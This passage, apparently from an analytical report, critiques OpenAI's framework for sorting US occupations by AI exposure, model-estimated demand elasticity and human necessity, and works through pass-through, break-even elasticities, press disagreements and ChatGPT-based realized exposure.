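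Pizzinelli and colleagues also found that high-exposure jobs with low complementarity were spread fairly evenly across the earnings distribution, while those with high complementarity were concentrated among the best paid. The second result comes partly from how the complementarity score is calculated, since education and training make up one-sixth of it. The researchers caution that even in a highly complementary occupation, workers who can't use AI may lose out.

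Later IMF work partly tests the measure. Georgieva (2026), in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, reports that in regions with high demand for AI skills, employment in AI-vulnerable occupations was 3.6% lower after five years than in regions with less demand. The underlying study, Jaumotte and colleagues' *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026), links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. The measure predicts this pattern, but the finding supports the complementarity adjustment only if equally exposed occupations with high complementarity did better.

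## Estimating how demand responds to lower prices

When each lawyer at a firm can handle more cases, the firm will keep them all busy only if lower fees attract enough new clients. Demand elasticity measures this response, and Richmond uses an estimate of it for each occupation to answer the flowchart's second question, whether AI is likely to reduce the number of workers needed.

Demand elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people want divided by the percentage change in price. It is normally negative, because people buy more when the price falls, but the figures below leave out the minus sign. If a 10% price cut raises sales by 15%, the elasticity is 1.5. Economists call demand "elastic" when this figure is above 1 and "inelastic" when it is below 1.

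### Why 1 is the benchmark

At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total after a price cut as before. If the whole price goes to wages, and wages stay the same, that money still pays for the same number of workers, who now produce more. Total spending grows when elasticity is above 1, so firms need more workers, and shrinks when it is below 1, so they need fewer.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (2026), an article coauthored by the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas, gives the example of a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. Then each worker becomes able to make ten a day. If people want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker and dismisses the other nine.

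The same example can show what happens when demand does respond. If productivity rises by a factor *A* and the price falls by the same factor, then with an elasticity of *ε*

workers needed = original workers × *A*^(*ε* − 1).

For *A* = 10, the calculator firm needs about 3 workers at an elasticity of 0.5, 10 workers at 1 and 32 at 1.5.

This benchmark assumes that the price falls by the same percentage as the labor needed for each calculator. If the price falls by only half that percentage, the elasticity has to be about 2 to keep everyone employed, at least for small changes.

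Richmond describes the hopeful case as an example of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount burned. Steam engines that got more work from each ton made coal worth using for many new purposes.

Labor differs from coal in that AI may be able to produce the extra output without more workers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore adds a second condition. Cheaper output raises demand for workers in an occupation only if customers respond strongly to price and technology can't easily replace those workers. If tutoring became so cheap that ten times as many pupils had a tutor, but nearly all the new tutors were chatbots, human tutors might lose work even though demand for tutoring was very elastic.

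*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates firms that can fill positions with either people or AI workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, well above the usual benchmark of 1, unemployment still rose by 7.2 percentage points. With an elasticity of 4, it rose by only 0.7 points, because firms grew enough to take on AI workers without replacing people. The elasticities are assumed, so the results don't show what will happen in any real occupation, but they suggest that an elasticity slightly above 1 may not be enough to protect jobs.

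### Cloth, steel and cars

The best-known historical evidence comes from *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019), which uses two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. Employment in cotton textiles and steel grew for a century or more while machines took over more of the work. Further automation later brought sharp job losses.

Bessen attributes this turn to a change in demand. The speed of automation can't explain it, because output per worker grew at a fairly steady rate throughout. In the early 19th century, cloth was expensive and the average adult had one set of clothing, so when machines made cloth cheaper, people bought a lot more. By the middle of the 20th century, most people had full closets, and another price cut no longer led to much extra buying.

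Bessen explains the pattern with a simple model. Cloth has many possible uses, some worth more than others, and people buy it for every use worth more than the price. The invented example below has 100 possible uses, with values spread evenly between $0 and $100. The price consists only of wages, at $10 an hour.

| Price of one piece | Pieces sold | Elasticity at this price | Hours of work per piece | Total hours of work |
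|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 160 |
| $50 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 250 |
| $20 | 80 | 0.25 | 2 | 160 |

As machines reduce the hours needed for each piece, total work rises until the elasticity drops to 1, after which total work shrinks. Bessen shows that several common distributions of the values produce this same rise and fall, and one of them closely fits the data for all three industries.

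The elasticity of demand for a product or an occupation can therefore change over time. Demand for software could be elastic now and become inelastic once most companies have the programs they want. Richmond similarly notes that AI could eventually make some output so abundant that demand no longer keeps up.

The size of the price change matters for the same reason. OpenAI's estimates are for a 10% fall in price, but AI may lower costs by more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts typical productivity gains at 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces and 20–60% in controlled studies. An estimate for a 10% cut may be too high for a 40% cut if the first part of the price fall satisfies most of people's extra demand.

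Bessen's cases are also a limited guide to AI. They cover three manufacturing industries over many decades, while Richmond is interested in the next few years and mostly in services. Incomes also rose over those decades, which made it easier to sell more cloth, although Bessen still finds a falling elasticity in the full analysis. Among the newer studies Bessen cites, several found that information technology raised employment in many industries and lowered it in others, while studies of robots found increases, decreases or no effect.

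### How OpenAI gets its numbers

No statistical agency publishes demand elasticities for each of 921 occupations, so Richmond asked a language model to estimate them. The longest description of the procedure has four steps.

1. Richmond builds a profile of the occupation from O\*NET, with its title, description, core and supplemental tasks, and broader work activities.
2. The profile is meant to show what the occupation produces, such as legal advice, restaurant service or public safety.
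3. Richmond asks the model to suppose that the customer price of this output falls by 10% because it costs less to produce, while its quality and scope stay the same.
4. The model estimates how much more of the output people, firms and governments would want over the next two to three years, and returns one central value for the elasticity.

Richmond also tells the model to give a higher elasticity if a lower price would bring in new buyers, more frequent use or more customization. The elasticity should be closer to zero if the quantity depends mainly on things like emergencies, legal mandates, public budgets, insurance payments or licensing. This guidance is sensible, but some results, such as the low estimate for firefighters, largely repeat it and are hardly independent findings.

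Public budgets are listed as a reason for low elasticity, but a fixed budget implies an elasticity of about 1. If a city always spends $1 million on building inspections and they become 10% cheaper, it can buy about 11% more of them. The elasticity is close to zero only if the city wants a fixed number of inspections and saves the rest of the money. A model that treats every fixed budget as a fixed quantity will give some public-sector jobs elasticities that are too low.

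Demand is also hard to estimate for the many occupations that don't sell anything directly, such as a bookkeeping clerk at a furniture company. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of the cost of a chair, making bookkeeping 10% cheaper lowers the cost of the chair by only 0.1%, which will hardly affect sales. But the company itself might want more detailed accounts at the lower cost. The estimate therefore depends on whether the model treats the company or the person who buys the chair as the customer, and the published description has no rule for this.

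Assuming constant quality makes the question clearer but leaves out part of what AI may do. A law firm might answer clients in an hour instead of a week, and more people might hire it even at the same price. Richmond acknowledges that the framework captures such changes only partly. But Richmond also lists better quality and shorter waits among the reasons output may grow in high-elasticity occupations. The estimates can't be evidence for those effects if the prompt excluded them.

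Richmond's descriptions of the procedure also disagree with one another:

- The main text names the model as GPT-5.4, while the appendix on elasticity names GPT-5.4-mini.
- The main text says the estimates concern demand for workers. In the appendix, Richmond tells the model to estimate only demand for the output, and not for the workers.
- The general appendix on method describes "structured rules" applied to titles and descriptions. The appendix on elasticity describes a prompt that also includes tasks and work activities.

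As with human necessity, the rules may be part of the prompt or may come from an earlier version of the method. The difference could matter for individual jobs. According to the general appendix, occupations in sales and marketing tend to get high elasticities, and those in health and care tend to get low ones. Telemarketing could be an exception. It is a sales occupation, but OpenAI gives it as an example of high automation risk, which would require demand too weak to offset the labor saved.

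### The published values

Richmond gives exact values for only a few occupations. Home health aides and housekeeping cleaners have an elasticity of 0.8, childcare workers 0.7, and teachers between 0.3 and 0.45. A 10% lower price would therefore raise demand for home care by about 8%, but demand for teaching by only 3% to 4.5%. A chart with a scale from 0 to 1.8 shows software developers and graphic designers among the occupations with the most elastic demand.

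Some of these values don't fit Richmond's own summary, which names home health aides and firefighters as examples of the least elastic occupations. The value for home health aides is 0.8, about twice the figure for teachers. An error of 0.3 would not be surprising for an estimate of this kind, and if the true value were 1.1, cheaper home care would increase total spending on it instead of reducing it. The method then uses the elasticity to estimate a net employment effect, so errors in values near 1 can change whether an occupation seems likely to gain or lose jobs.

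Richmond considers the estimates "largely consistent" with published research and offers two comparisons. One is with Autor and Dorn, who noted in 2013 that demand for manual work often responds little to price. Their observation fits the values below 1 for cleaning and care, but it is too imprecise to show whether 0.8 is a better estimate than 0.4.

The other comparison is numerical. Richmond cites *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining* (Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg, 2025) for an elasticity of 0.72 for teachers in Wisconsin, but the study is about Pennsylvania. The figure is also roughly 1.6 to 2.4 times OpenAI's own values for teachers, so it is a poor example of consistency.

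More importantly, OpenAI's prompt is about how much more teaching people would want if it became cheaper, while Angerhofer and colleagues modeled how school districts divide a fixed budget between teachers and other things, such as buildings, computers and other staff. Their 0.72 means that if teachers' pay fell by 10%, districts would hire about 7% more teachers. Districts could do that by buying fewer computers, even if nobody wanted any more schooling. The two numbers could differ a lot and both be right, so comparing them gives almost no information about whether OpenAI's estimates are accurate.

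### Can a language model supply such numbers?

Richmond says the method is "in the spirit of" *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026). Asirvatham works at OpenAI, and Mokski did too while working on the paper. The three researchers tested how well OpenAI's GPT models can turn speeches, images, recordings and other material into numbers, such as a rating from 0 to 100 of how populist a speech is. They compared the models' answers with human evaluators' on more than 1,000 tasks and found the two generally indistinguishable. Rewording the instructions made little difference.

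This is good evidence that a language model can rate or classify a text. Estimating a market response is a different task because the answer isn't in the text. A careful reader can judge from a speech how populist it is, but the O\*NET profile of a graphic designer only describes what designers do. It doesn't include what they charge or how many more logos people would order at a lower price.

Asirvatham and colleagues want measurements to be "direct" as well as accurate, meaning that the answer should come from the material given to the model, not from memorized facts or related clues. A model that estimates elasticity from a job profile has to rely on memory and related clues, because the profile contains no data on prices or sales. Its estimates aren't necessarily bad, since it may have learned a lot of useful economics in training, but the tests in the paper don't show how good they are.

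Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, distinguish between using a model's output to predict an outcome and using it to measure something. For prediction, researchers have to make sure that the model didn't see the answers in training. For measurement, they need a "validation sample", a smaller set of cases measured by the best available method, to find the size and direction of the model's errors.

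For OpenAI's elasticities, a validation sample could work like this. Researchers would choose perhaps 60 of the 921 occupations at random and estimate how demand for their output responds to price, using real prices and quantities. They could then correct the average for all occupations:

corrected average = model's average for all 921 + average of (market estimate − model's estimate) in the sample.

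If the model's average were 0.9 and its estimates in the sample were 0.2 too high on average, the corrected average would be 0.7. Researchers could use the same approach to correct the share of occupations above 1. It would help less with any single occupation, because errors can differ between jobs. For the flowchart, the sample would mainly show how often the model puts jobs on the wrong side of 1.

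The market estimates used for comparison would also have to be new. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description of 10,000 bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore everything after the date of the bill, it still completed 330. A language model could similarly repeat elasticities from published studies. Comparing its estimates with those studies would then overstate how well it estimates the many elasticities that nobody has studied.

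Checking whether several models agree would be cheaper, but *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan 2026) explains why agreement is weak evidence. The leading models have similar designs and learn from overlapping texts, so they often make the same mistakes. For example, if economics textbooks understate how much people respond to the price of health care, every model may do so too.

Disagreement, however, would be a useful warning. Dell and Rambachan describe a study that repeated annotation tasks from 21 published papers and found that a few different wordings of the prompt could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Asirvatham and colleagues' finding that wording matters little, though the results may depend on the task and on how much the prompts differ. Since the models in the earlier exposure tests disagreed by large margins,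 it would be worth testing whether GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini give the same elasticities, which OpenAI could do in an afternoon.

Richmond calls elasticity the "least directly observed" part of the framework and warns that the values are no substitute for good causal evidence. There is still a reasonable case for using them, because a framework that ignored demand would treat graphic designers and firefighters alike in this respect, and the model's estimate that demand for design responds more to price is probably right. As with exposure, though, rough values may be good enough to rank occupations but not to determine which side of a cutoff each one falls on.

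Until there is a validation sample, the best safeguard would be to show how much the results depend on the elasticity estimates. For example, OpenAI could raise and lower every estimate by 0.3 and report how many jobs change groups. If only a few million of the 148 million jobs did, the lack of market data would be much less worrying.

### The missing market data

No public set of elasticities for US occupations based on actual prices and sales appears to exist. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) listed what researchers did and didn't know about AI and employment in October 2025, the unknowns included which jobs will have growing demand. The Argument, an online magazine, reports that Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data, and that other economists feel the same urgency. In Imas's account of automation, elasticity is one of the two main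 factors that determine whether workers gain or lose from AI, so data on prices and quantities would be an obvious part of such a project.

To estimate elasticity, researchers need more than data on prices and sales. They need a price change that comes from the cost of the work rather than from a change in what customers want. For example, if a boom in new businesses raises demand for logos, designers may charge more. Prices and sales would then rise together, and a simple comparison would make it look as if higher prices increase demand.

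AI may itself provide such changes, because it lowers costs for some services earlier than for others. Freelance marketplaces would be a good source of data, since they record how many jobs clients post and what they pay. OpenAI already has a research partnership with one, Upwork, whose data could give usable estimates for designers, translators and some developers. Estimates for teachers or nurses would be much harder to get, because the people who use their services seldom pay for them directly.

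## Sorting the occupations into four groups

Richmond combines exposure and demand in a scatter plot with one dot for each US occupation. A dot's horizontal position shows how much of the working week goes to tasks that suit AI well. Its vertical position shows how employment would change if AI made workers 10% more productive at their tasks. One line separates more exposed occupations from less exposed ones, and another separates occupations expected to gain jobs from those expected to lose them. The occupations expected to lose jobs are then divided by human necessity.

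### The decision sequence

Together, the plot and the flowchart imply this procedure:

1. Find the share of working time that people in the occupation spend on exposed tasks. If it is less than about 15 hours of a 40-hour week, or 37.5%, the occupation faces less immediate change and the sorting stops there.
2. Suppose AI makes workers 10% more productive at the exposed tasks, and estimate the net employment effect. If it is positive, the occupation will grow with AI.
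3. If the net effect is zero or negative, ask whether the work strongly needs a person. If it does, the occupation will reorganize. If it doesn't, the occupation is at high automation risk.

The net employment effect has two parts. The direct effect is the fall in labor needed to produce the same output, because the exposed tasks take less time. The scale effect is the rise in labor needed to meet higher demand, because cheaper or better output sells more. An occupation grows only if the scale effect is larger than the direct effect.

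The 10% productivity gain is a standard test applied to every occupation, not a forecast. With that gain, a task that used to take 11 minutes takes 10, a saving of about 9.1%. Multiplying that saving by each group's average exposure gives a direct effect of −8.2% for jobs at high automation risk, −6.6% for those that grow with AI, −6.1% for those that will reorganize and −2.5% for those with less immediate change. The exposure step therefore removes occupations that would lose few jobs even if demand didn't respond.

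The group names suggest bigger differences than this test measures. Only the sign of the net effect counts, so an expected decline of 0.2% leads to the same branch as a decline of 4%. Human necessity then affects an occupation's group but not its expected decline, so two occupations with an expected decline of 3% can end up in different groups because one of them requires a license. The license would matter more if AI became much more capable, since it would keep employment in that occupation from falling close to zero.

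### Rules missing from the US report

Anyone repeating the US sorting would have to guess several rules, starting with the exposure cutoff. Richmond's caption to the plot puts the cutoff at roughly 15 hours of a 40-hour week, but the line is labeled "Half-week cutoff", which would be 20 hours. An occupation with 17 exposed hours would be above the first cutoff but below the second.

What the hours measure is also unclear, because the axis shows time on "strongly AI-applicable" tasks, a term Richmond doesn't define. The term may mean theoretical exposure, or a stricter measure that leaves out some exposed tasks. The European version has a clear cutoff, 50% of theoretical exposure, but Richmond chose it to reproduce the US split as closely as possible with European data, so it doesn't show which meaning applies.

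One can at least rule out actual AI use as the measure for this step. If an occupation needed a realized exposure of 37.5% to pass, each of the three exposed groups would average at least 37.5%, but the highest average is 23.8%. Richmond does write in an appendix that use "defines the scale of possible change", and it could still affect a later step, such as the size of the net effect.

Other gaps concern the remaining steps:

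- GPT-5.4 recorded why each occupation needs a person, while the flowchart depends on how strongly. Presumably any occupation with a physical, regulatory or relational label counts as strong, but Richmond doesn't confirm it.
- If the need for a person is weak, an "insufficient or ambiguous" demand response puts the occupation at high automation risk. Richmond gives no range for "ambiguous", and the European version treats some small declines the opposite way, as reorganization.
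- In the flowchart, low exposure is the only way into the group with less immediate change. Elsewhere, Richmond defines that group as occupations whose exposure, necessity and elasticity don't yet point clearly to one outcome. By that definition, a highly exposed occupation could also belong there.

The most important gap is that the US report gives no formula for the direct or scale effects. In the European report, Richmond takes both from a separate model-based estimate rather than calculating them from the elasticity. That procedure's name includes "us-production", which suggests that the US numbers came from something similar. If they did, the choice between growth and decline depends on a language model's judgment about employment itself, and the elasticity estimates may have less influence than the report implies.

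### A worked example

This example is illustrative and is not OpenAI's calculation. In an invented occupation, people work 40 hours a week and spend 24 of them, or 60%, on exposed tasks. If AI makes them 10% more productive at those tasks, the tasks take 24/1.1, or 21.8, hours. A week's output then takes 37.8 hours instead of 40, so the direct effect is −5.5%.

For the scale effect, suppose at first that wages in this occupation are the entire cost of the service and that the whole saving reaches the customer. The price then also falls by 5.5%. With an elasticity of 0.4, sales rise by 2.2%, and

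employment = 0.9455 × 1.0218 ≈ 0.966 of its old level,

a net effect of −3.4%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 8.2%, and

employment = 0.9455 × 1.0818 ≈ 1.023 of its old level,

a net effect of +2.3%. The occupation with the higher elasticity joins the growth group. The other will either reorganize or be at high automation risk, depending on whether it needs a person.

However, the price of a service usually covers rent, equipment and other people's work as well as one occupation's wages. If this occupation's labor is only 60% of the cost, the price falls by 3.3% instead of 5.5%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by only 4.9%, and the net effect is −0.8%. The occupation leaves the growth group, even though the AI is just as good and customers are just as sensitive to price.

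### Who gets the saving

The employer may also keep some of the saving. Economists call the share that reaches customers as lower prices "pass-through". It tends to be high where many firms compete for the same customers. A firm with few rivals can leave its price almost unchanged and keep most of the saving as profit.

| Case | Fall in price | Direct effect | Scale effect | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
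| Elasticity 0.4, whole saving reaches the price | 5.5% | −5.5% | +2.1% | −3.4% |
| Elasticity 1.5, whole saving reaches the price | 5.5% | −5.5% | +7.7% | +2.3% |
| Elasticity 1.5, labor is 60% of cost | 3.3% | −5.5% | +4.6% | −0.8% |
| Elasticity 1.5, half the saving reaches the price | 2.7% | −5.5% | +3.9% | −1.6% |

*Illustration with 60% of time exposed and a 10% productivity gain. Rounding explains small differences in the sums.*

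Workers could also get part of the saving. Imas argues that when AI takes over some of a job's tasks, workers can concentrate on the rest, become more valuable and typically earn more. Higher pay, however, limits how far the price can fall. In the example with an elasticity of 1.5 and full pass-through, a 3% pay rise would turn the 2.3% gain in employment into a 1.7% loss, unless the quality of the work also improved.

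A rough rule gives the elasticity at which employment stays the same:

break-even elasticity ≈ 1 / (labor's share of cost × pass-through).

If labor is the whole cost and the whole saving reaches the customer, the break-even point is about 1, the benchmark from the calculator firm. If labor is 60% of the cost, the break-even point rises to about 1.7. If, in addition, only half the saving reaches the customer, it rises to about 3.3.

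These numbers are high compared with OpenAI's estimates. The scale on Richmond's elasticity chart ends at 1.8, so if labor were 60% of the cost in every occupation, hardly any could grow from lower prices alone. Yet 12% of US jobs are in the growth group. Either Richmond assumes nearly the whole saving reaches customers in those occupations, or something besides price raises demand.

The appendix on elasticity at least partly supports the second explanation, because Richmond includes shorter waits, better quality and wider access in the scale effect. But a reader can't tell how much of the expected growth comes from price and how much from these other improvements. Richmond says in the European report that pass-through is not separately observed, so even OpenAI may not know the split.

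### Larger gains and fixed posts

An occupation that passes the test at a 10% gain can fail it at a larger one. Suppose the elasticity is 1.1, labor is the entire cost and the whole saving reaches the customer. In the example, a 10% gain at the exposed tasks then raises employment by 0.2%. A 30% gain, the top of the usual range in real workplaces according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lowers it by 0.7%. Employment falls at the larger gain because the example assumes that each further dollar off the price brings in the same number of extra sales, so the elasticity falls with the price, as in the cloth example.

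The arithmetic also works badly for positions that can't be divided. Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute who has been working with OpenAI, gives an example in National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. Cheaper software could create more work for software engineers, but a company needs only one chief executive, even if that executive's work becomes much cheaper.

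A weak demand response is a poor sign of falling employment in jobs where an employer needs one person and can't hire a fraction of one. With no demand response and 60% exposure, the formula gives a 5.5% fall in the number of chief executives. But each company would still need one, so as long as the number of companies stayed the same, the number of chief executives would too, and most would have more time for other things. A small office with a single receptionist is in a similar position until AI does enough of the work for the office to manage without one.

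A negative net effect doesn't necessarily mean layoffs either. In the simulated labor market of *Displacement Is Endogenous*, employment fell by an average of 21.6 people when the elasticity was 1.5. Reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of that drop and layoffs for 8.6. If real employers behaved the same way, an occupation at high automation risk could shrink mostly because employers hired fewer newcomers.

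### The US results

There is no public list of the 921 classifications, so the best available guide to what each group contains is the examples in OpenAI's web article and early press coverage. A day after the Axios story, MarketWatch published a longer list of examples in Kollmeyer's *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*.

| Group | Share and approximate jobs | OpenAI's article | Axios | Kollmeyer |
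|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18%, 27 million | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders, some bookkeeping and administrative roles | Data entry, bookkeeping, customer service | Administrative support, data entry, bookkeeping, editing |
| Will reorganize | 24%, 35 million | Lawyers, accountants, software developers, financial analysts, teachers | Human resources specialists | Legal services, accountants, financial analysts, technical writers |
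| Grow with AI | 12%, 18 million | Tutors, mental-health counselors, personal financial advisers, some health-care professionals | Software developers | Software engineering, graphic design, creative arts |
| Less immediate change | 46%, 68 million | Electricians, plumbers, roofers, construction laborers, many food-service workers | Teachers, home health aides | Health care, skilled trades, education, hospitality |

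The lists agree most on the high-risk group, which includes data entry and bookkeeping in all three. Legal work, accounting and financial analysis also seem fairly reliable examples of reorganization. The group with less immediate change is mostly physical work, and a few very large occupations may make up much of the group. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025), the United States had 4.0 million home health and personal care aides and 3.8 million fast food and counter workers in May 2024. If all of them belong in this group, they make up more than a tenth of it.

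The growth group is the hardest to picture. The Bureau counted 270,480 personal financial advisers and 440,380 counselors for mental health, addiction and behavioral disorders, together only about 4% of the group's 18 million jobs. Software developers would add another 1.65 million, or 9%.

Many of the others may be in sales and marketing, because Richmond says these occupations tend to get high elasticities. But retail salespersons, for example, who hold 3.8 million jobs, are not on any of the three lists. Which group they are in could change that group's share by about 2.6 percentage points.

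### Which jobs the percentages cover

Most of the differences between OpenAI's totals have plausible explanations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 154.2 million payroll jobs in May 2024. Richmond's total of 153.7 million is 99.7% of that, which matches the report's stated coverage of US employment. "Employment" in the report therefore almost certainly means payroll jobs. The Bureau's count excludes the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, household workers and most of agriculture, so a freelance graphic designer or a partner in an unincorporated law firm wouldn't appear in any of the four groups.

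The flowchart's total of 147.9 million is 5.8 million lower, possibly because some occupations lack detailed data. O\*NET has 1,016 occupational titles but full data for only 923, two more than the framework covers. The rest include many broad catch-all categories, such as those labeled "all other". The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that researchers who combine O\*NET with employment data have to decide how to handle such mismatches. Richmond's larger total may include every job with some kind of match, while the flowchart's may include only jobs with a complete set of scores.

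The 152 million in the web article's picture matches neither total. It may come from an earlier or later run of the same analysis.

The missing jobs could change the results only a little. If all 5.8 million belonged in the high automation risk group, adding them would raise that group's share of jobs from 18% to 21%. If none did, its share would fall to 17%.

Richmond gives the reorganizing group 24% of jobs in most places and 25% in one, probably because of rounding. The four shares add up to 101% if this one is 25%, so a true share close to 24.5% could have been rounded to 25% in one place and lowered to 24% elsewhere to make the total 100%. Moving software developers from the growth group into this one would also raise its share by about a point, but that would reduce the growth group to 11%, and Richmond gives it 12% in both places.

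### Occupations in more than one group

OpenAI's article lists software developers and teachers under reorganization, but Axios doesn't, and rounding can't explain the difference. Kollmeyer agrees with Axios on both occupations. Kollmeyer isn't fully reliable, since Kollmeyer's article says the jobs at highest risk show the least realized exposure, when they show the most. But Axios had early access to the study and reported on it independently, so a simple press error is less likely.

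OpenAI's article may use "reorganize" more loosely than the report does. It describes these jobs as remaining "recognizably human" while their tasks change, and says only that AI "could" reduce the labor some activities require. The flowchart's conditions are stricter than this description, which fits developers and teachers even if the number of developers grows and most of a teacher's day stays the same.

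The high elasticity estimate for software developers suggests growth. Ronnie Chatterji also sounded hopeful in an interview with Axios. He said that many more people are writing code now, although people had assumed the amount of code would stay fixed when coding tools arrived, and that more people might be willing to pay for it.

The worked example shows why high elasticity may not be enough for employment to grow. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment rose when workers' pay made up all of the price customers paid, but fell when it made up only 60%. If the net effect for developers is slightly negative, their group depends on human necessity. Nobody needs a license to write most software, and the work is neither physical nor obviously relational. Developers could count as reorganizing if GPT-5.4 rated human accountability for the code as necessary. Otherwise they would be at high automation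 risk. Small differences in two estimates could therefore put these 1.65 million workers in any of three groups.

The disagreement over teachers, whose group depends on their exposure, more likely comes from the cutoff. The invented teacher who spent 14 hours a week on planning and marking would fall just short of the 15-hour cutoff. A teacher who spent 17 hours on the same work would meet that cutoff but not the "half-week" cutoff of 20. The same exposure score could therefore lead to both placements, depending on how the cutoff is read. The difference could also come from Richmond's broader definition of less immediate change, which can include exposed jobs without a clear outcome.

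Kollmeyer and OpenAI probably disagree less about health care. Kollmeyer puts it in the "less immediate change" group, while OpenAI expects jobs for mental-health counselors and some other health professionals to grow. Both can be right, because bedside care has little exposure to AI, while counseling involves a lot of talking and note-taking. But Richmond's elasticities for health occupations tend to be low, so the forecast of growth in counseling would have to rest on an unusually high estimate for that occupation or on easier access to care.

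Kollmeyer's list also puts editing at high automation risk but technical writing in the reorganizing group, although the two are similar and neither usually requires a license or physical presence. Perhaps GPT-5.4 assigned more accountability to writing a safety manual than to editing an article. Another prompt could easily change such a fine distinction.

These conflicts have a limited effect on the national percentages. Public schools employed about 2.7 million elementary, middle and secondary teachers in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, not counting special education or vocational teachers. Developers and these teachers together hold about 2.9% of the jobs in the flowchart. If the published shares follow the press accounts, using OpenAI's examples would raise the reorganizing group from 24% to about 27%. If the shares follow OpenAI's examples, using the press accounts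 would lower it to about 21%.

The effect on any single occupation is much larger. In the worked example with full pass-through, an error of 0.3 in the elasticity moves the net effect by about 1.5 percentage points, so an occupation with an estimated gain of 1% could actually be one that shrinks. OpenAI could help by publishing each occupation's net effect and exposure and flagging those close to a cutoff, because a developer or teacher would learn more from "slightly above zero, and uncertain" than from a group name.

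Random errors of this kind partly cancel out across hundreds of occupations, but an error shared by all of them would not. If the method assumes too much pass-through everywhere, some occupations in the growth group belong in the high automation risk or reorganization groups, and correcting the error would move none into the growth group. The estimate that 12% of jobs will grow with AI is therefore less robust than the estimate that 54% pass the exposure test.

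## Checking the groups against ChatGPT use

Language models estimated the demand and human necessity behind the four groups, so the framework needs a check against what people actually do. Richmond uses ChatGPT conversations for this check. Use is roughly three times as heavy in high-risk jobs, but on the published figures, nearly all of that difference follows from the exposure scores themselves. Richmond nevertheless presents it as validation. In a panel discussion that OpenAI hosted in April, Richmond, Chatterji and two other researchers also argued that usage data give a more grounded picture of AI's effect on work than exposure alone.

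### From conversations to a score

Richmond's measure of use is called realized exposure. It estimates how much of an occupation's exposed task time already shows up in work-related ChatGPT use. (Richmond sometimes calls it "observed exposure", which is also Anthropic's name for a different measure, built from Claude use.) The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Take conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts in the second half of 2025 and keep those that seem to be about work.
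2. Match them to O\*NET tasks, and find each task's share of the conversations.
3. Find each task's expected share, which is its share of all the time that US workers spend working.
4. Divide the actual share by the expected share. A task at its expected rate counts as fully realized and a task at half that rate as half realized. Anything above the expected rate still counts only as fully realized.
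5. For each occupation, multiply the time spent on each exposed task by this result, add up the hours and divide by total working time.

The invented teacher from earlier spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week planning lessons and 6 hours marking, for a theoretical exposure of 35%. Suppose lesson planning takes up 0.6% of all US working time but 0.9% of work-related ChatGPT conversations. The ratio is 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1, so all 8 hours count. Suppose marking takes up 0.4% of working time but only 0.04% of conversations. The ratio is 0.1, so only 0.6 of an hour counts. The teacher's realized exposure is 8.6/40, or 21.5%.

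Richmond describes realized exposure as the part of a working week that goes to tasks people already bring to AI, which is easy to misread as a count of hours. The 21.5% figure for teachers doesn't mean that they use ChatGPT for that much of their week. The method compares two sets of percentages, so realized exposure would stay the same if everyone sent ten times as many messages about the same mix of tasks. Richmond plans to index later updates to the 2025 level, so they may show growth, but the first figures can't show how heavily anyone uses AI.

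The figures do show that people use ChatGPT for a very different mix of tasks from the one that fills their working time. Average realized exposure, weighting the four groups by their share of jobs, is about 13.5%. This average adds up the smaller of the two shares for each exposed task, so if Richmond calculated both sets of shares over all work, about 13.5% of conversations count toward the scores. The other 86% or so would be about tasks already at the cap, or tasks that the 2023 labels class as unexposed. A few very popular uses can therefore make ChatGPT use look low for every other task, even if millions of people use it for that task.

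### Where the threefold difference comes from

Richmond calls the gap between theoretical and realized exposure the "capability overhang". The last column of the table shows realized exposure as a share of theoretical exposure.

| Group | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure | Gap (percentage points) | Exposed work realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 66.2 | 26% |
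| Grow with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 49.7 | 31% |
| Will reorganize | 67.1% | 14.9% | 52.3 | 22% |
| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 21.0 | 23% |

*The first three columns of figures are from Richmond.*

ChatGPT use, measured by realized exposure, is about 1.8 times as high in the high-risk group as the average for all jobs. It is 3.7 times that of the group with less immediate change and 1.6 times that of the reorganizing group, but only 1.05 times that of the growth group.

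None of these ratios is quite 3. Richmond's comparison is with jobs "facing less immediate pressure", which sounds like the less-change group, but that group's ratio of 3.7 would normally round to 4. Combining that group with the reorganizing one gives a ratio of about 2.6. OpenAI may also have calculated its figure differently, for example without the cap or by giving every occupation equal weight.

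The exact ratio matters less than the 3.3-fold difference in theoretical exposure that already exists between the high-risk and less-change groups. Richmond put occupations in the less-change group because little of their work is exposed, and realized exposure counts only exposed work. If the measure counted a quarter of the exposed work in every job as realized, the high-risk group would score 22.5% and the less-change group 6.9%, a ratio of 3.3, even though people were no more inclined to use AI in one group than in the other.

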